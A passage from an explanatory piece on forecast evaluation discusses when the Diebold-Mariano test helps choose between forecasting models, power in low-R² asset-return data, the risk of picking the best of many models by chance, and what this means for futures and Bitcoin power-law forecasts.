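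Testing did better in their other designs. When neither candidate model was correct, the test with ordinary critical values beat the plain comparison at 100 observations. In a design based on British inflation, adding the test reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200 observations, although the working paper's conclusion describes the effect as a deterioration.

Asset returns resemble the cases in which the Diebold-Mariano test helped, because the simple model is nearly true and even long samples contain little information. The test's power depends on the sample size times R², so 2,000 daily returns with an R² of 0.5% are about as informative as 100 observations with an R² of 10%. Costantini and Kunst compared only two models at a time. An analyst who tries dozens and keeps the one with the smallest error will usually keep one that did well by chance, as in the example of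 ten worthless models.

The objection makes no difference to the futures study, because none of the 280 error ratios was below one, so an analyst who ignored significance and picked the smaller error would still have chosen no change every time. It does affect the choice for Bitcoin at 12 to 24 months, where the power law had the smaller error but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Someone who must produce a two-year forecast could reasonably use the power law or average the two forecasts, but a claim that Bitcoin's price is predictable would need stronger evidence than 11 overlapping forecasts.
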